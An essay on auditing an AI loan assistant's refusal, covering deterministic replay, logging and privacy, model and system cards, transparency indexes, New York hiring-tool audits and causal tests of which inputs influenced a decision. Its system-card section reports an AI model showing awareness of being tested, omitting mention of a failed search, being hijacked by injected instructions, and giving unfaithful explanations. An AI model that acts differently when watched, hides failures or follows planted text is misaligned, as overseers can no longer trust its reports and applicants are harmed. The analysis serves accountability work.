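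Most flips don't change the decision. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that varying only the server load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. In a test by Qi and colleagues, it changed two of 188 function calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. But the changes are unlikely to be spread evenly across decisions. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the numerical noise hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and has its largest effect between about 0.2 and 0.8. An applicant whose file makes refusal almost certain will probably see the same result in every replay. Borderline decisions are the least repeatable, and they are also the ones applicants have the most reason to complain about.

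### The price of an exact rerun

Batch-invariant programs run more slowly because they can't use some of the shortcuts that make batching fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Within weeks, the developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, added a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and describes a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable above temperature zero too.

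Gond and colleagues objected that this slows the server for every user even if only one needs it. In their test, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second, but 415 when one of those requests required determinism. In their alternative, the server runs at full speed, then recomputes that request's tokens in a fixed arrangement and discards any that differ. They list auditing among the uses that would justify the extra work.

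By November 2026, the slowdown from making decisions repeatable had shrunk much further, and it is no longer a good reason for a lender to accept unrepeatable ones. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast programs and hold constant only the choices between them that would otherwise depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard one, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. Qi and colleagues give the protected request a slot of fixed size in a batch of fixed size. One version added less than 1% to the running time of ordinary batching in a standard framework.

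A bank should still test the setting on its own model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. With one Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With a Gemma model, one configuration of that mode matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons across different batches. A mismatch in the scores may not change any token, but it means the guarantee does not hold. Qin and colleagues' own engine has a machine-checked proof of determinism and passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

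All these guarantees apply to a fixed configuration of model, software and hardware, so the log has to record that configuration. A replay on newer processors may still give a different result. The bank also has to switch the mode on before the decision. Switching it on afterwards gives the auditor a repeatable answer, but it may not be the answer the applicant got.

### If only a distribution comes back

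If the original run was not repeatable, the auditor can still rerun the file many times and count the outcomes. If the assistant refuses in 7 of 10 runs, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. With 70 refusals in 100 runs, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%.

A matching replay is then weak evidence that the log is genuine. If the assistant refuses this file 70% of the time, an invented refusal would also match 70% of the replays. A persistent mismatch is more informative. If none of 200 replays ends in refusal, the true refusal rate is very probably below 1.5%, and the auditor should suspect that the logged prompt or model version is wrong. The mismatch doesn't prove this, because a bank with 100,000 applications a year will produce some very unlikely results, and those are the ones people complain about.

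If the software reports token probabilities, the auditor could read the probability of "refuse" from a single run. This can mislead when the model reasons before answering, because the probability depends on that run's reasoning, which would differ in another run.

An auditor has to answer questions about causes by comparing rates. For example, to test whether the neighbourhood mattered, the auditor compares how often the assistant refuses with and without that sentence in the note. Reliably detecting a difference between refusal rates of 70% and 60% takes about 350 runs of each version.

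The bank would do better to catch such inconsistency before the decision by running each application several times and sending those with mixed results to an officer for full review.

### Records in two organisations

A bank that rents its model from a provider can log only what it sends and receives. The provider holds the weights, the details of the software and hardware and, with some models, the full reasoning trace. Only the provider could know which other requests were in the same batch. Storing those requests to allow an exact replay would mean keeping other customers' data for one applicant's case, which is another reason to use batch-invariant computation.

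The applicant also has to trust what each organisation reports about itself. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists a deployer that lies about which model it runs among the threats that oversight must address. Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers for such cases. The provider would sign a short reference to an entry in its own log and a few non-sensitive facts, such as the model version, and the bank would store the signed reference with the decision. An auditor could then confirm that the two records belong together without seeing the provider's confidential data. The pointer is of little use if the provider later deletes the entry, so the contract should specify how long the entry is kept. The bank could also ask for notice before a model version changes or is retired, and for a way to rerun old requests until the complaint period ends.

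### What banks can afford to keep

The log needed to replay the decision contains the applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and the caseworker's opinion of her. Data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. Ojewale and colleagues advise logging metadata rather than raw text, which helps protect privacy but makes a replay impossible.

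Current software tends to favour privacy over complete logs. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data about how programs run. The 2025 versions of its conventions for generative AI define fields for the requested model, the responding model, the temperature, the seed and the number of tokens, but advise against recording prompts and answers by default. GitLab's *LLM logging*, the company's instructions to its own developers, forbids logging user inputs and complete prompts without explicit permission. Only the obligatory fields are logged unless a special setting is turned on. Defaults like these suit a coding assistant, but a lender that adopted them could not replay a decision about an applicant, although it could tell her which model had processed her file.

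Solozobov suggests keeping records at three levels of detail: light, sampled and full. Sampling works for monitoring a system, but a refused applicant needs a record of her own case, so a lender would have to keep a full record of at least every refusal.

The bank can partly solve this by keeping the sensitive text outside the chain. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, stores hashes in place of sensitive values, so that somebody can disclose a value later and prove that it is the original. For short values, the bank has to add a random secret before hashing. Otherwise anyone could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and find the applicant's debt ratio by checking which hash matches. The bank can keep the text itself in a separate store that few people can access, and delete it when the retention period ends. The chain can still be verified after that, but nobody will be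 able to replay the refusal.

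## Model cards, system cards and technical documentation

A decision log records one run of the loan assistant. To judge that run, the auditor also needs to know what the assistant was meant to do, what data went into it and where it tends to fail. Organisations put this information in documentation, which comes in four common kinds:

| Document | What it describes | Who writes it, and for whom |
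|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset: why somebody collected it, how, and what it contains | The dataset's creators, for people who may train or test a model on it |
| Model card | A trained model: intended use, test results, limitations | The developer, for people choosing or using the model |
| System card | A released AI system: the model and the safeguards around it | The AI company, for customers, researchers and the public |
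| Technical documentation | A high-risk system under the AI Act: design, data, testing, human oversight | The provider, for the authorities |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, modeled on those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed with model cards in 2019. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for programs that write model cards, describes them as structured summaries of a model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to report performance separately for different demographic groups. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now publish one with each major model.

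Developers write model cards and system cards largely by custom, but the EU AI Act makes technical documentation compulsory for high-risk systems. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 11 will require providers to write it before a system goes into use and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, including the system's intended purpose, its general logic, the origin of its training data, its test results and its foreseeable risks. A bank that builds a loan assistant on another company's model will also have to describe how it used and modified that model.

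Annex IV also requires a description of "the relevance of the different parameters". For a points-based scorecard, the provider could supply the table of points. A language model has no such table, so its documentation can describe only how it tends to behave.

### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

Suppose the bank's assistant runs on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is one of the most detailed documents a bank could get about a commercial model. It covers harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, health questions, factual errors, whether the model follows restrictions, and whether it deceives users. The longest parts cover biological and cybersecurity risks and the safeguards against them, because Astra is the first model OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber capability.

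OpenAI ran most of the tests itself, but several outside organisations contributed. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested for misbehaviour. The security firm Gray Swan tried to hijack the model with hidden instructions. SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, and Irregular tested its hacking skills. Four more firms, unnamed in the card, attacked the safeguards.

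Apollo, one of the outside testers, had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI included this caveat in the card, which makes the rest of the card somewhat more credible.

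A few results would help an auditor investigating why the applicant was refused a loan. One concerns prompt injection, in which text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is reason enough to search the applicant's documents for anything that reads like an instruction, even though the chance on a single attempt is lower and few people would plant an instruction to refuse a loan.

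Another test gave the model tasks that required a search when the search tool was unavailable. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra failed to mention the problem in 1.6% of cases, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the loan case, an assistant that could not reach the lending policy might rely on what it learned in training about such policies and recommend a refusal without mentioning the failed search. The auditor can check for this in the logged tool results, which matters far more if the bank was still using the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

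The card also describes a monitoring system that OpenAI runs on Astra when customers use the model with tools. The system checks for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions, such as transferring private data, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. OpenAI does not apply it to its Chat Completions interface. An auditor should therefore find out which interface the assistant used and whether there was an alert during the applicant's run. The auditor could infer little about the refusal from the absence of an alert, because an assistant that counts an applicant's neighbourhood against them may be staying well within its instructions.

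The card has much less on the questions that matter most in this case. It has no section on lending, intended uses or differences in treatment between demographic groups, although group comparisons were central to the original proposal for model cards. OpenAI describes the training data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information. An auditor who suspects that the neighbourhood influenced the refusal will find no evidence for or against this in the card. OpenAI also warns that Astra's reasoning traces are less informative to a monitor than its predecessor's, so the auditor cannot count on them to provide that evidence.

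Even a test of lending decisions would have left some doubt, because OpenAI did not test the bank's assistant, which has its own instructions, lending policy and search tool. Any of these could change how the model treats a file. The model can also change after the card comes out. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released. The auditor therefore has to check which version a result applies to and compare it with the dated version in the log.

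Cards also change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test. It recorded the correction in a change log, so readers can tell that the figures differ from those of 3 September. A bank that relied on a card when it approved a model should keep a dated copy in its audit trail, because the auditor needs to know what the risk committee could have read at the time.

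### Cards for smaller open models

The bank might instead have chosen a smaller open model from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing them. Its card would typically be a short page accompanying the model's files. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 cards from the site by category. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how to make sense of the model's outputs. An engineer could install most of these models using the card alone, but a risk committee would find it harder to decide whether to approve one for lending.

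*What's documented in AI?* (2024), a much larger study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, and developers rarely filled in the section on limitations, according to the summary in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026). Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were sparse or missing, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more weekly downloads. Developers therefore have some incentive to write better cards, though the limitations section may not be what attracts users.

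Coverage is much better among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the 500 had fields specifically about safety, though this information was often buried in a general description. Some relevant documents were also hard to find. Alibaba had announced a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither their cards nor their licences mentioned it.

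The two studies are compatible because most models on the site are experiments that hardly anyone downloads. A bank would probably choose a popular model, so the second study is the better guide to what it would find.

Documentation of datasets follows the same pattern. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 7,433 dataset cards on the site in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But a good dataset card helps only if the model's developer discloses using the dataset. An analysis of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that developers disclosed the training datasets for only 14% of them and gave information about bias for 18%.

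A short card matters less for an open model than it would for Astra, because the bank can keep its own copy of the weights, run thousands of test applications through the model, much as Agarwal and colleagues did, and write the missing section itself. The bank could test Astra this way too, but only while OpenAI still offers that version.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Large developers publish more than the average Hugging Face user, but how much more varies by company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information a company should disclose. The indicators cover the model itself, its use after release, and the resources used to build it, such as data and computing power. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information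 for the other six. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Companies submitted their own reports for the first time in 2024, and much of that year's rise came from information they first made public in those reports. Part of the fall in 2025 occurred because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

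But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Companies that release their models' weights also don't necessarily disclose much else. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30.

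Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. This is a problem for the auditor of the loan case, because the model may have picked up a connection between neighbourhoods and credit from its training data. Without knowing what the data were, the auditor can still test for the connection but has less reason to think of it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score well on them and still do badly on a new loan file.

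A bank could reasonably use the index to choose a supplier. But a supplier's perfect score would not explain why the bank refused an applicant, because the indicators cover what a company discloses about its models in general. An applicant refused by a bank that used an IBM model would know no more about what counted against her than one refused by a bank that used an xAI model.

### Published audits of hiring tools in New York

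Some laws require organisations to publish test results for a system as they use it. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* does this for automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of it on their website.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the audit compares how often each group scores above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each by the higher rate gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. Under the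 four-fifths rule, US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with that law.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports, published up to early November 2024. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. However, 83% reported that information on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and this can change the result considerably. Suppose that another 20 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio falls to 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1:

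(40 + 0) / (100 + 20) ÷ 0.5 = 0.67

(40 + 20) / (100 + 20) ÷ 0.5 = 1.00

When Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The bounds rest on a deliberately extreme assumption. If the applicants with missing data were distributed across groups like the other applicants, the share falls to 28%, which is still too high to conclude from a published ratio above 0.8 that there is no problem.

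Employers may also combine their data with data from other employers that use the same tool. A company can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions, even if it set a different passing score from the others. Some audits instead used artificial test data, which can't show how the tool treats real people. In at least one of these audits, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random.

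Employers often replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared before they could verify it. If a candidate complains a year after being rejected, the audit in force at the time of the rejection may no longer be available.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.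 The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It is hard to know how many employers break the law, because an employer may decide that its tool falls outside the definition and publish nothing. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

Better enforcement would produce more audits, and probably more accurate ones, but they would still contain no information about individual candidates. One of the 60 women rejected in the example could learn from a flawless audit that the tool selected 40% of women and 50% of men, but she would not learn her own score, what lowered it, or whether she would have advanced as a man. The law requires the employer to notify candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. She might learn from that notice that the tool assessed her communication skills, but not how well she did or whether they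 led to her rejection.

### Using documentation to investigate one refusal

Documentation can help an auditor judge a single decision, partly because a decision can be improper whatever caused it. According to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Suppose the bank's technical documentation describes the assistant as a tool for summarising loan files, but staff asked it for recommendations. The auditor can then object to the refusal without knowing whether the debt ratio or the neighbourhood led to it. Similarly, if the documentation shows that the bank tested the assistant only on salaried employees and the applicant is self-employed, the bank had no evidence that the assistant would assess her file properly.

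Documentation also helps the auditor decide which influences to test. Suppose the applicant's file has 20 parts that might have affected the recommendation. To remove each part in turn and compare the results with the original, the auditor needs 21 versions of the file. Each version needs about 350 runs to distinguish a refusal rate of 70% from one of 60%, or about 7,350 runs in total. If the documentation points to three likely influences, the auditor needs only four versions and about 1,400 runs.

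Running fewer tests also reduces false alarms, which matters more than saving computing time. With the usual statistical threshold, a test of a part that has no influence still gives a positive result 5% of the time. If none of the 20 parts had any influence and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64% when testing all of them and about 14% when testing three. If an auditor tests everything, a bank under pressure could choose the most convenient positive result as its explanation.

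An auditor can use several documents to decide what to test. The Astra card gives reasons to look for hidden instructions and failed searches. The lending policy does not allow a refusal over one missed payment, so the auditor should test whether that payment changed the outcome. The bank's own tests before release might have shown that the assistant reacts to the names of neighbourhoods. If the bank never ran such tests, the auditor should still test the neighbourhood, since a risk may be undocumented only because nobody looked for it.

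Even the best documentation can't show the auditor which of these influences affected the applicant's case. Suppose the bank had found before release that removing the neighbourhood from the file reversed 4 out of every 100 refusals. Before examining her file, the auditor could estimate a chance of about 4% that removing her neighbourhood would reverse her refusal. The chance may be higher if she was close to being approved, or lower if her debts were very large, but the average doesn't account for those details. To find out, the auditor has to test her file with the neighbourhood removed.

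## What it means for an input to influence an output

An input influences an output if changing that input, while holding other specified factors fixed, would change the output or its probability. An auditor tests this kind of counterfactual claim by removing the neighbourhood from the applicant's file and running the assistant again.

Removing one passage at a time in this way is a leave-one-out test. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, calculate the score of a passage like this:

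score = P(answer, given the full file) − P(answer, given the file without the passage)

The "answer" is the one the model gave with the full file. If the model refuses 70% of the time with the full file and 52% of the time without the sentence about the neighbourhood, that sentence has a score of 0.18. A negative score would mean the sentence helped her.

### Two lenders with the same log

The log contains only one of the two numbers in that subtraction, at best. The argument that a log can't settle questions of influence has three premises and a conclusion:

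1. The log of a decision records one set of inputs and the output that followed.
2. Influence depends on what the output would have been with other inputs.
3. Two systems can agree on one set of inputs and disagree on others.
4. The log alone therefore can't show which inputs had influence.

Suppose Lender A refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 40%. Lender B ignores debts and refuses everyone from certain postcodes. Our applicant has a debt ratio of 43% and lives in one of those postcodes.

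| File | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted: 43%, her postcode | Refuse | Refuse |
| 35%, her postcode | Approve | Refuse |
| 43%, another postcode | Refuse | Approve |

Each lender's log contains only the first row, so the two logs are identical. They could even include the same stated reason, if Lender B's software attaches a stock sentence about debt to every refusal.

*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) formalizes this argument for an auditor who must either approve a system or block it. If a safe system and a harmful one produce the same records with the same probabilities, any rule that uses only the records, however sophisticated, will approve both equally often. The rule must be wrong at least half the time for one of the two systems. If it gives no decision in 20% of cases, it is still wrong at least 40% of the time for one of them.

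More logs can help, though. If Lender B's records include another refused applicant from the same postcode, with a debt ratio of 30%, the auditor can rule out Lender A's policy. With a fixed rule and two variables, a modest number of logs might be enough. But a language model receives thousands of tokens, and real files rarely differ in only one respect. If people in the refused postcodes also tend to have more debt, refusals will rise with both. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) surveyed methods for tracing failures and found that most rely on the runs that somebody happened to record. These methods can identify plausible causes, but an association doesn't show that changing one of them would have changed the outcome.

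### If the bank still has the model

An auditor who has the bank's model as well as the log can alter the file and see whether the output changes, which is the best reason to preserve both. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, conclude that a reviewer who wants to know what a model would have done needs either the original model in working order or stored results from tests run while it was available. In a census they cite, 22 retired commercial models had lasted a median of 16.4 months. A bank can easily foresee a question about neighbourhoods, so each time it refuses someone, it could change the neighbourhood in the file and record whether the output changes.

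A newer model is a poor substitute for the original. Ku and Siddiqui compared a Llama model with the replacement its hosting company recommended, and the two disagreed on 19 of 50 approve-or-decline cases, though their settings differed somewhat. Being able to rerun the system matters more than how sophisticated the analysis is. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for finding which AI agent caused a failure, outperformed existing methods only where it could rerun the system, and matched them on 184 logs that nobody could rerun.

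An auditor with a working copy of the model still has to decide which comparison to run. Suppose the assistant switches from approval to refusal at a debt ratio of about 40%. Comparing the applicant's 43% with 41% makes the ratio appear to have no influence, while comparing it with 38% makes it appear decisive. The official commentary on Regulation B, the American credit rule, offers two possible benchmarks, the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score and the average among all applicants. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a benchmark close to the approval threshold, because a refusal letter should help applicants see where they fell short. That seems right for the debt ratio. A neighbourhood has no passing score, so the auditor has to either delete it or replace it with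 another, and replacing it with a wealthy district may give a different result from replacing it with an average one.

The altered file should also be one that the assistant could plausibly receive. If the auditor deletes the debt ratio, the assistant may refuse the application because it is incomplete. For a similar reason, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) avoids removing steps from an agent's work and instead redraws them from the agent's usual behaviour. Replacing 43% with 35% causes a different problem, because the income and monthly payments on the form still give a ratio of 43%. The auditor can lower the payments too, but then the form no longer matches the credit report. To keep the file consistent, the auditor has to change the ratio, the payments and the credit report, and the audit report should list all three changes. This is why the definition of influence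 requires the auditor to state what stayed fixed.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on medical and business records. An earlier method of altering records produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer cases, so the researchers compared each record with real ones that differed from it in at most two features. A bank could look for such near-matches among its past applications, but it would find few for a file that includes a caseworker's free-text note.

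The number of possible tests also makes influence hard to trace. If the file has 20 segments and the auditor can keep or remove each one, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. With 350 runs of each, the auditor would need about 367 million runs for one complaint, which would cost $3.7 million at one cent per run. *AUDITA* has the same problem because its computing time doubles with each added suspect, which limits it to about eight suspects if it must finish within one second. A sensible auditor would test far fewer subsets. Removing each segment alone and each pair of segments takes 211 versions of the file, including the original, or about 74,000 runs at a cost of $740. The auditor could still miss an influence that appears only when three or more segments change together.

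### Two reasons for one refusal

Removing inputs in pairs is worth the extra work because removing them one at a time can give a badly misleading result. For example, the assistant might refuse anyone with a high debt ratio or a missed payment, or it might refuse only people with both.

| File | Either suffices | Both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted: high ratio and missed payment | Refuse | Refuse |
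| Missed payment removed | Refuse | Approve |
| Ratio lowered to 35% | Refuse | Approve |
| Both changed | Approve | Approve |

Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because of two factors. If both were necessary for the refusal, removing either one would reverse the decision, so both pass the test. If either was sufficient, removing only one would change nothing, so neither passes. In that second case, the leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single input is removed, are both zero, and a lender that relied on them would have no principal reason to put in its refusal letter. Other methods, such as Shapley values, would divide the influence between the two factors.

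An auditor who saw only the two zeros might conclude that something else, perhaps the neighbourhood, caused the refusal. The auditor can check this against the last row of the table, where both factors change. If the assistant then approves, the refusal depended on those factors. If it still refuses, the auditor has to look for another cause.

A score can also be zero because two opposite effects cancel out, as Mahale shows with a constructed example. A high debt ratio might count against the applicant but also lead the assistant to give more weight to her steady salary.

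Redundancy is common in real documents, which often state the same fact in several places. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, asked four models questions about long documents such as financial reports, then masked the place where the benchmark located the answer. For questions whose answer also appeared elsewhere, between 41% and 56% of each model's correct answers stayed correct after this masking, but not after the researchers masked every copy they had found. The applicant's debt ratio might appear on her form, in the credit report and in the caseworker's note, so the auditor has to change all three. Even then, as Yuan and colleagues point out, the test shows only that the answer depends on the fact, not which copy the model used.

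If both factors are necessary for a refusal, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been approved with a debt ratio of 38%. If either factor is enough, this is false, and she could spend a year paying off debts only for the assistant to refuse her again over the missed payment.

It also matters to the bank, whose policy permits a refusal over the debt ratio but not over a single missed payment. If either is enough for the assistant to refuse, the bank can correctly say that it would have refused her anyway on a permitted ground. But the assistant would also refuse an applicant whose only problem was one missed payment, so the auditor should report that rule even though it didn't change her result.

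### Halpern and Pearl's two arsonists

Most people would be reluctant to say that a refusal had no cause merely because it had two sufficient ones. An influential attempt to define causes in a way that handles such cases comes from the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match would have burned it down. In slightly simplified form, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

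- The factor was present and the outcome occurred.
- We can set the other factors in such a way that the outcome depends on this one, and doing so would not by itself have prevented the outcome.
- The cause includes nothing superfluous, such as an arsonist's sneeze.

The second condition lets us test the debt ratio in an imagined file with no missed payment. That file still leads to a refusal, because the ratio alone is enough for one. Lowering the ratio then changes the refusal to an approval, so the ratio is a cause. By the same reasoning, the missed payment is a cause too.

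One objection is that the definition calls each factor a cause whether either one suffices or both are necessary, although the applicant would need different advice in each case. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a stricter version that avoids this. When we test one factor, we may hold the others only at the values they actually had, so we can no longer suppose that there was no missed payment. If either factor suffices, the two together are now a cause, and each is only part of it. If both are necessary, each is still a cause by itself.

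The stricter version is more useful for an audit, because an applicant who reads that a problem was "part of a cause" can see that fixing it alone may not be enough. Under either definition, the auditor still has to run the language model to find out how its output depends on each factor, which Halpern and Pearl assume is already known. Readers would learn more from an audit report that included all four rows of the table than from any verdict about which factor was the cause.

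### Present, processed, influential, permitted

When people say that a system "used" a piece of information, they can mean several things. The log shows that the caseworker's sentence about the neighbourhood was in the prompt. The model also processed the sentence, since its calculation takes in the whole context. Researchers can sometimes follow the information further with a probe, a small program that they train to read information from a model's internal activity. If a probe can recover the neighbourhood from the activity just before the recommendation, the information was still available inside the model at that point, but the model may not have used it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this distinction and recommends intervening on the model to see whether its behaviour changes.

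Whether an input made a difference to a decision does not depend on whether it was a legitimate ground for that decision. At Lender B, the applicant's debt ratio of 43% would have justified a refusal but did not contribute to the one the applicant received. This is probably the easiest case to get wrong, because anyone who finds a good reason in the file will be tempted to assume that it was the real one.

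Software can encourage the same mistake. Cheng and colleagues built a tool that highlights evidence for the decisions of language models that choose an answer without writing any text first. They trained it to predict leave-one-out scores, but they wanted it to find passages relevant to the question, whether or not the model had relied on them. The tool can highlight evidence for the correct answer even when the model answers incorrectly. This would help a loan officer check a recommendation, but an auditor of Lender B might see the debt ratio highlighted and close the case.

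### When the variable is not in the file

Sometimes the characteristic that matters most isn't in the log. The bank may not record applicants' ethnicity, so the auditor can't change it and rerun the assistant. But other details can act as proxies, meaning they carry information about the missing characteristic. A postcode is a common example, and a name or first language can be another.

Proxies also tend to be redundant. If the auditor deletes the caseworker's remark about the neighbourhood but leaves the address on the form, the recommendation may stay the same because the address alone is enough to produce it. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the neighbourhood made no difference.

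*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes neutralising all the known proxies for a protected characteristic at once and scoring the candidate again. If the scoring system always gives the same result for the same input, this takes only two runs per decision. The method flags a decision only when neutralising the proxies changes the outcome. But it can't detect the influence of proxies missing from the list of known ones, so an unflagged decision may still be discriminatory.

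If changing the postcode turns the refusal into an approval, the postcode made a difference, but the auditor doesn't yet know what it was a proxy for. It might have stood for the residents' ethnicity or the local unemployment rate, and the log of one refusal isn't enough to tell which. The auditor would have to find out who lives in each district and compare results across many applicants, much as Agarwal and colleagues did with mortgage applications.

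### Faithful and plausible explanations

The applicant will receive a short explanation rather than the test results. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually influenced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. "Your debt ratio is too high" is equally plausible from either lender, but faithful only from Lender A. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model's reasoning would not need one. They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model's full reasoning leaves something out.

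Mayne and colleagues test whether an explanation is faithful by checking whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Five models then predicted each model's answers to similar cases, with and without seeing its explanation. On balance, the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model that wrote them. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to predict the wrong answer.

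In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The first explanation looked reasonable by itself, and only the second run showed that it was unfaithful.

Shanklin and colleagues show that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that an explanation has to match the model's behaviour, but that this requirement does not determine what the explanation claims.

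Suppose the bank explains the loan assistant's refusal by the debt ratio alone. Sufficiency measures whether the named factor is enough to produce the decision without the others. Comprehensiveness measures whether the decision changes when the named factor is removed. Under the rule where either factor is enough for refusal, the bank's explanation gets a perfect score on sufficiency and the worst possible score on comprehensiveness. Under the rule that requires both factors, the scores are reversed.

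So the sentence "We refused your application because of your debt ratio" can be true in one sense and false in another. If either factor suffices, the bank could instead write, "Your debt ratio was enough for a refusal, and so was your missed payment." The applicant would then know that she has two problems to fix, and that the assistant was breaking the bank's lending policy. The bank may prefer the shorter version because it doesn't reveal the policy breach.

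## Scoring the factors behind a credit refusal

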